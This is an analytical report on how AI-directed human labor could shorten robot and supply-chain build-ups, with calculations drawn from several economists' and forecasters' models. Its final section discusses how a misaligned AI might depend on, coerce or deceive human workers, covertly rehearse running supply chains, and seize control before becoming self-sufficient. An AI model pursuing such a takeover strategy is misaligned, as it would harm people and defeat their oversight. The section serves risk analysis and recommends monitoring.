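Automation probably won't cover every task, and economists disagree about how much the remaining tasks would hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of essential tasks, where more of one only partly makes up for less of another. A robot arm with twice as many welds but no wiring can't move. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

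The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well tasks can replace one another. At σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra output from one is worthless without more of the others. As σ approaches 1, no single task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5, in line with many estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, despite the enormous increase in computing power. This is expected if computers can't easily replace other inputs.

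Their calculation for cognitive work applies directly to the beginning of the human stage. They suppose that AI does all cognitive tasks with unlimited productivity, and that people currently earn a third of national income for those tasks. If nothing else changes, output rises by only 50%, or by 14% at σ = 0.25, because manual work and machines still limit production.

AI direction could change some of those other things. Suppose manual workers earn another third of income and machines the rest. If all the office workers moved to manual jobs, doubling the manual workforce, the same formula would give twice today's output at σ = 0.5. If coaching then doubled what each person did, output would rise to 2.4 times today's level. With the present stock of machines, it could never exceed three times today's level, however many workers there were or however skilled they became. Tripling the efficiency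 of whole firms, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, would raise the multiple from 2.4 to about 7, close to the earlier estimate with a fixed stock of machines.

Binder considers a much later stage, when people still have to do one task in 20. He argues that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could all do the remaining one. This assumes that the remaining task takes up 5% of today's working hours. If it took up 20%, production could grow only fivefold.

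Jones and Tonetti's formulas can be used to test this claim. The table shows the maximum rise in output if machines do 95% of the work with unlimited productivity. In the middle column, people initially do everything and can all move to the remaining tasks. In the last column, only the people already doing those tasks work on them.

| σ | Everyone moves to the remaining tasks | Workers stay where they are |
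|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 times | No increase |
| 0.25 | 54 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 20 times |

If workers can move freely, Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore the most conservative result, because it assumes a fixed recipe. If they can't, that recipe allows no growth. The claim depends much more on whether other people can learn the remaining tasks than on how many there are.

Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as an example of work that seems likely to stay human for decades. An accountant whose job has disappeared can't simply take over from an electrician. If only a quarter of the workforce could do the remaining work, a fixed recipe would allow fivefold growth rather than 20-fold. An AI that could guide an inexperienced person through the wiring would let more people do this work, so directing people could remain valuable long after robots had taken over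 most physical jobs.

Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by the time output has grown 20-fold. That takes a little over four doublings, or roughly a decade with 50% saving and a half-year lag. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that pace, a decade would automate only about a sixth of them. Their estimate is shaky because they got it by asking ChatGPT how much of each industry was automated at different dates, and they label the paper very preliminary. Still, it implies that Binder's timeline requires AI to automate the hardest tasks far faster than people automated the easier ones.

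If 5% of tasks never become automated, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their main simulation also shows much slower near-term growth than Binder's. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Most of this disagreement arises because Jones and Tonetti project a gradual process based on past automation, while Binder asks what happens once machines can do everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* similarly argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen.

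## How many years of dependence on human workers would AI direction remove?

No forecaster has published this number. Kokotajlo comes closest, with one timetable for people working alone and another for superintelligence in charge. But both timetables end when production reaches a certain rate, and AI could still need human workers after that. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman estimated how long AI would depend on human workers if it directed the build-up, but not how long it would depend on them if it didn't. The years saved below are therefore this report's own calculations, based on growth rates and speed-ups that others have proposed.

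### Converting a speed-up into years

AI direction could shorten a build-up in three ways:

- A one-time gain lifts production to a level it would otherwise have reached later. If output rises by a factor *m*, and the production rate would otherwise double every *T* years, the gain saves *T* × log₂(*m*) years.
- Faster growth shortens the whole build-up in proportion. If production grows *k* times as fast, measured in doublings per year, a build-up of *B* years takes *B*/*k* years and the saving is *B*(1 − 1/*k*).
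- Quicker construction removes part of a fixed wait. If the first factories open after 8 months instead of 12, production reaches every later level four months sooner.

Humanoid production was 16,000 a year in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider 10 million a year plausible three years after a surge in demand. Reaching that rate requires a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. If production doubles every ten months, as production of four-legged robots has done recently, the build-up takes 7.7 years. The table also shows a faster and a slower case, with all times in years.

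| Production doubles every | Length of the build-up | Saved by a one-time 2x gain | Saved by a one-time 10x gain | Saved by halving the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 months | 7.7 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 months | 12.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

A tenfold rise in output would cover only 3.3 of the 9.3 doublings. Growing about 1.6 times as fast would save as much time. A four- to eightfold rise, which seems easier to defend for a rich country, would save 1.7 to 2.5 years in the ten-month case. The experiments in Indian factories and biology laboratories would together give roughly a 1.9-fold rise, which would save about nine months.

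If output rose tenfold over five years at a steady percentage rate, rather than all at once, the saving would still be 2.8 years, because the build-up itself would last about five years. If the same gain took eight years, the saving would fall to two years.

Production has grown since 2025, and humanoid makers reached a rate of 64,000 robots a year in the third quarter of 2026. Reaching 10 million a year from there would take 7.3 doublings, or 6.1 years at ten months each. Halving the doubling time would now save 3 years, down from 3.9 at the 2025 rate, but a one-time tenfold gain would still save 2.8. Faster growth saves more time the earlier it starts, while a one-time tenfold gain saves the same amount whenever it arrives, as long as production still has to grow at least tenfold.

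Faster construction would usually save less time, about three or four months at the fastest Chinese pace, or a year or more if Western builders could halve their construction time. The saving could be larger if companies build cautiously. A company that waits for each factory to sell its output before starting the next one faces the construction delay every time, so cutting four months per factory would save a year over three rounds of building.

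In the example, a tenfold gain and a halved doubling time would together save 5.3 years, less than the 6.6-year sum of their separate savings, because the tenfold gain leaves fewer doublings to shorten.

The time savings can also disappear entirely if the productivity gain doesn't extend to whatever is in short supply. By Denain and Rivière's figures, today's makers of reducers could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and their current plans imply that output doubles about every two years. At that pace, they would need 8.6 years to reach 10 million humanoids a year, so a tenfold gain in the robot factories alone would save no time. If the reducer makers also raised their output tenfold, they could supply 10 million a year after only two years. The robot factories would then again be the bottleneck, and the saving would be 3.7 years.

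This example is too pessimistic about the suppliers, who would surely expand faster if robot companies urgently needed more parts. But a reader of Todd's post argued that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck in manufacturing. Car plants are surrounded by companies that make motors, pumps and seats, each with its own suppliers, and a storm or a missing memory chip can stop the whole plant. The reader thought robots would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production, partly because each one has so many joints to test and calibrate. An AI that directed only the final assembly line would hardly change that estimate.

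### Years saved in the published forecasts

Kokotajlo expects that people would take five years to reach production of a billion robots a year and that superintelligence would take about one year, a saving of about four years. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster. That would cut 8.5 to 15 years from his 17-year path, which assumes no car plants are converted.

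Most of the gap between these results comes from how long each forecaster thinks people would take by themselves, rather than from disagreement about AI. The table applies the same speed-ups to four baselines.

| Build-up under human management | Years saved at 2x speed | At 5x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Denain and Rivière, 10 million a year after a surge in demand) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
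| 5 years (Kokotajlo, and roughly Todd with car plants converted) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 7.7 years (the example above) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 17 years (Todd without conversion) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 15.3 |

Doubling the speed-up from five to ten adds only a tenth of the baseline to the saving, while making the baseline more than three times as long makes the saving more than three times as large. Kokotajlo's own factor of five, applied to Todd's 17 years, would save almost 14. So a forecaster who expects slower progress under human managers will estimate that AI saves more years, even with the same speed-up. Todd's range has also shrunk since he wrote, because about 14 doublings now separate current production from a billion robots a year. The same guess would now give a saving of 7 to 12.6 years.

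To isolate the effect of AI direction, we should compare two worlds that both have useful robots and eager buyers, one where AI manages the build-up and one where people do. The three-year and five-year baselines come closer to that comparison than the 17-year baseline. In a world without advanced AI, robots would stay clumsy and few companies would want them, so 17 years could even be too short. But using that world as the baseline counts the value of better robot software as part of the effect of directing people.

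They also leave less room for AI to help. If superintelligence did everything five times as fast as the human managers in Denain and Rivière's scenario, a Chinese robot factory that takes six to nine months to build at top speed would open in five to eight weeks. That is hard to believe for the first round of factories, because pouring concrete, getting machine tools and doing test runs all take time. A saving of one to four years seems reasonable, though the upper end would require both superintelligence and a build-up on the scale of the whole car industry.

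### What would end the dependence

Shulman judged AI's independence from human workers by when robots could do more physical work than people, a stricter test than a high rate of production. He reasoned that once AI could do the thinking, manual labor would be the scarcest resource. Even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, so an AI that took over those tasks could get far more manual work out of the same people. He put hand motions at perhaps 10% of all work and concluded that a rich country could expand its manual labor about tenfold. That estimate is based on time, and a technician who uses their hands for six minutes an hour can't necessarily use them for sixty. The workers would help convert the car industry to making robots, and, judging by weight, it could produce a billion a year. Shulman said the robots would be able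 to do more physical work than people "in less than a year", and their number would then double within months.

If one robot working around the clock replaces four people, 500 million robots would match 2 billion manual workers. At a billion robots a year, making them would take six months. A fast refit of an American car plant takes another six to ten months, and nobody has tried to refit all of them at once. Shulman didn't specify when his year begins. His figure is just about possible if it begins when the conversion is well under way, but if it begins when the AI arrives, the whole industry would have to convert faster than the best single plants have.

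Comparing the work of robots and people also makes better direction seem to prolong the dependence, because if AI coaching doubles what each person does, it takes twice as many robots to overtake them. It is more useful to ask what would happen if people stopped working.

Cotra considers the most extreme case, in which every human suddenly dies. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, robots and supporting industries, that could still keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. At first the AI systems could make room for more copies by shrinking their software to run on fewer chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, etch the chips, and construct and power buildings to house them, while repairing everything that broke. To keep growing for long, they would also have to find new materials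 and sources of energy, cope with heat and pollution from their factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition covers what AI systems actually run, which may be less than they could run. If all humans died while people still maintained the power stations, the grid might fail before even very capable AI systems could build enough robots to take over. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI systems could run and what they do run would last long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as fast as they can, and thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

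In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out finer-grained milestones based on how an industry's output would change without people. Every major industry today would produce nothing without them, because even the best combine harvester needs a farmer. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce anything at all, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

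Self-sufficiency requires more than bare adequacy. Suppose a fifth of all chips wear out each year and the machines alone can replace only a tenth. They pass the test for adequacy, but the AI population shrinks until it can't maintain itself. AI-directed human labor can multiply an industry's output without bringing it any closer to adequacy, since output would still fall to zero if the people left. It shortens the dependence only through what the workers build. Cotra thinks that once AI has automated its own research, the remaining work will mostly be installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots and other machines for it to operate. If she is right, robot production would determine much of the timetable, and the years saved above would also shorten the time to self-sufficiency.

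### Cotra and Lee's disagreement

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with Cotra, put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why today's humanoids aren't much use. Cotra suspects that their brains limit them more than their bodies do. Lee doesn't think any robot comes close to the human hand, which has a dense sense of touch and can apply exactly the right force. He thinks walking and dancing are easier because they are mostly physics, while picking something up without crushing it takes much finer control. He also compares robots with aircraft, which outdo birds in many ways, though engineers have no idea how to build a machine that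 flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Skin also heals after a cut, and steel and plastic may never do anything similar.

Having a person control a robot tests its hardware separately from its software. A reader of Todd's post described a student-built machine that, with a human operator, could vacuum, make coffee, empty a dishwasher, fold laundry and cook a meal. Its parts cost about $30,000, or perhaps $20,000 without the operator's equipment. This supports Cotra, since the hardware was evidently good enough for a wide range of chores under intelligent control. But videos of chores don't show how fast the robot worked or how many hours it ran before something broke. Binder, in Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also expects that an AI able to do most remote work could learn to operate robots, and that other copies could then use what one copy had learned.

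Lee said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, even if people had to redesign machines with bigger knobs. He therefore considers reliability a more serious obstacle than dexterity. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere, probably because engineers had to make them easier to repair and the profit on each delivery was small. He sees the same pattern in self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

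Repair is also the kind of job people would probably keep longest. Another of Todd's readers described flights to Monterrey, Mexico, a city full of new, highly automated factories. Perhaps 80% of the passengers looked like technicians, many wearing the shirts of equipment makers whose machines they were on their way to service. An AI that could coach a local worker through the repair would make the flight unnecessary and keep robots in use for longer, but the local worker would still be needed.

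Cotra expects companies to train AI on experts' tacit skill. Lee wasn't sure this would be worthwhile in chip factories, where machines already do most of the routine work and replacing people might save only their salaries. Cotra replied that AI companies already strain the capacity of the chipmaker TSMC, so anything that let it open new plants sooner would be very valuable. Her argument is strongest for famous bottlenecks like TSMC and weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream, where no one has a strong reason to automate a particular job. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text, and she expects robots to learn many physical skills at about the same time too.

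Lee doubts that a few thousand people could cover the remaining jobs in AI's supply chains, partly because the jobs would be in many different places. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%.

The number of years AI direction would save depends on whose forecast we use. If it made Lee's 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass production five times faster, it would save 8 to 16 years. But most of his median of 50 years comes before the prototype exists, while engineers work out how to make bodies that are dexterous, durable and cheap. Better direction of factory workers would do little to shorten that stage, though AI research might help. Cotra's ten-year forecast already assumes large increases in AI ability and rapid automation of physical work, so subtracting the years saved from it would count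 the same help twice.

Lee and Cotra both said what would change their minds. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. Shipments are rising quickly, but few of the robots do factory or warehouse work yet, so the growth is weaker evidence against his view than it seems. Cotra would want to see robots take over more of the tasks in power plants and chip factories, and she would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

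Cotra thinks that if superintelligent AI skipped humanoid robots, it might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce on their own. The AI might then need human workers only for a few years of research.

### What this means for a misaligned AI

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The AI would need the last of these even after a catastrophe began, because it would have to find survivors while the economy collapsed.

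Robots with good hands would not be enough to end an AI's dependence on human workers. A post from the research group AI Impacts points out that most people have capable hands and still can't make advanced chips. An AI might believe it could run the whole supply chain alone, but unless it had tried, it would be risking its existence on untested skills. A cautious AI would want to rehearse first, and a rehearsal that included new mines and chip factories would take years and be hard to hide.

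Directing human workers would shorten this wait, but the AI would need their cooperation throughout. In the worked example, even a tenfold gain leaves about five years of building. The formula for a one-time gain can also be used to calculate the delay if workers quit. If half the workforce quit for good and production halved, the build-up would fall behind by one doubling time, or ten months. If 90% quit, it would fall behind by 2.8 years. A partial strike would delay the AI without stopping it, unless the strikers included people it could not replace, such as the technicians who set up precision machines.

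Workers may also cooperate readily, because they don't have to share an AI's goals, or know them, to fit motors into robot legs for good wages. To them, the early years could look like an ordinary industrial boom with unusually close supervision.

Being needed also doesn't guarantee people a good bargain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a negotiation over resources between humanity and an AI that doesn't care about people. The AI will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without human help, which is what Cotra's milestones measure. If AI makes each unit of resources four times as productive in human hands, people in the model need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get that much through trade only while the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. Their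 bargaining position could therefore fail well before AI is self-sufficient, when machines could do most of the work alone but people would still be quite useful.

In Mohseni's model, people can also keep some leverage if they can impose losses on the AI when talks fail, but a given loss matters less as the AI grows more productive. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Lee's doubts about robots are in effect doubts about this assumption.

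In the model, if the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, they undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had with no deal. This happens even if the AI can't do without the help. AI coaching would let millions of people compete for jobs that once required scarce experts, so it could remove most workers' leverage years before robots removed the need for workers. Leverage would remain with whoever controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, or with workers who managed to act together across companies and countries.

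Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control before they are self-sufficient, while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Rulers have always depended on the labor of the people they ruled. AI direction of workers would then be a way to govern as well as to build robots, and the AI could take its time acquiring the capabilities it still lacked, by coercing or deceiving some of the people it needed. While it depended on people, it would have a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them free. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. For the same reason, the one to four years that AI direction might remove are not an estimate of how much less time people would have to prevent a takeover.

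AI direction could also reduce the number of people an AI needs. If that number were 30 million today, in line with Cotra's guess, and AI direction made each of them ten times as productive, 3 million would be enough. That is still about a thousand times the size of the small groups that an AI might coerce or recruit, and the AI would need robots to close the rest of the gap. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that AI production relies on, find out how many people could disappear without affecting it, and track that number over time. Mohseni similarly recommends monitoring how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires people, separately from how capable the AI is. Such a count would have to distinguish jobs that robots have taken over from jobs that fewer, better-directed people now do, because those people could still refuse to work.
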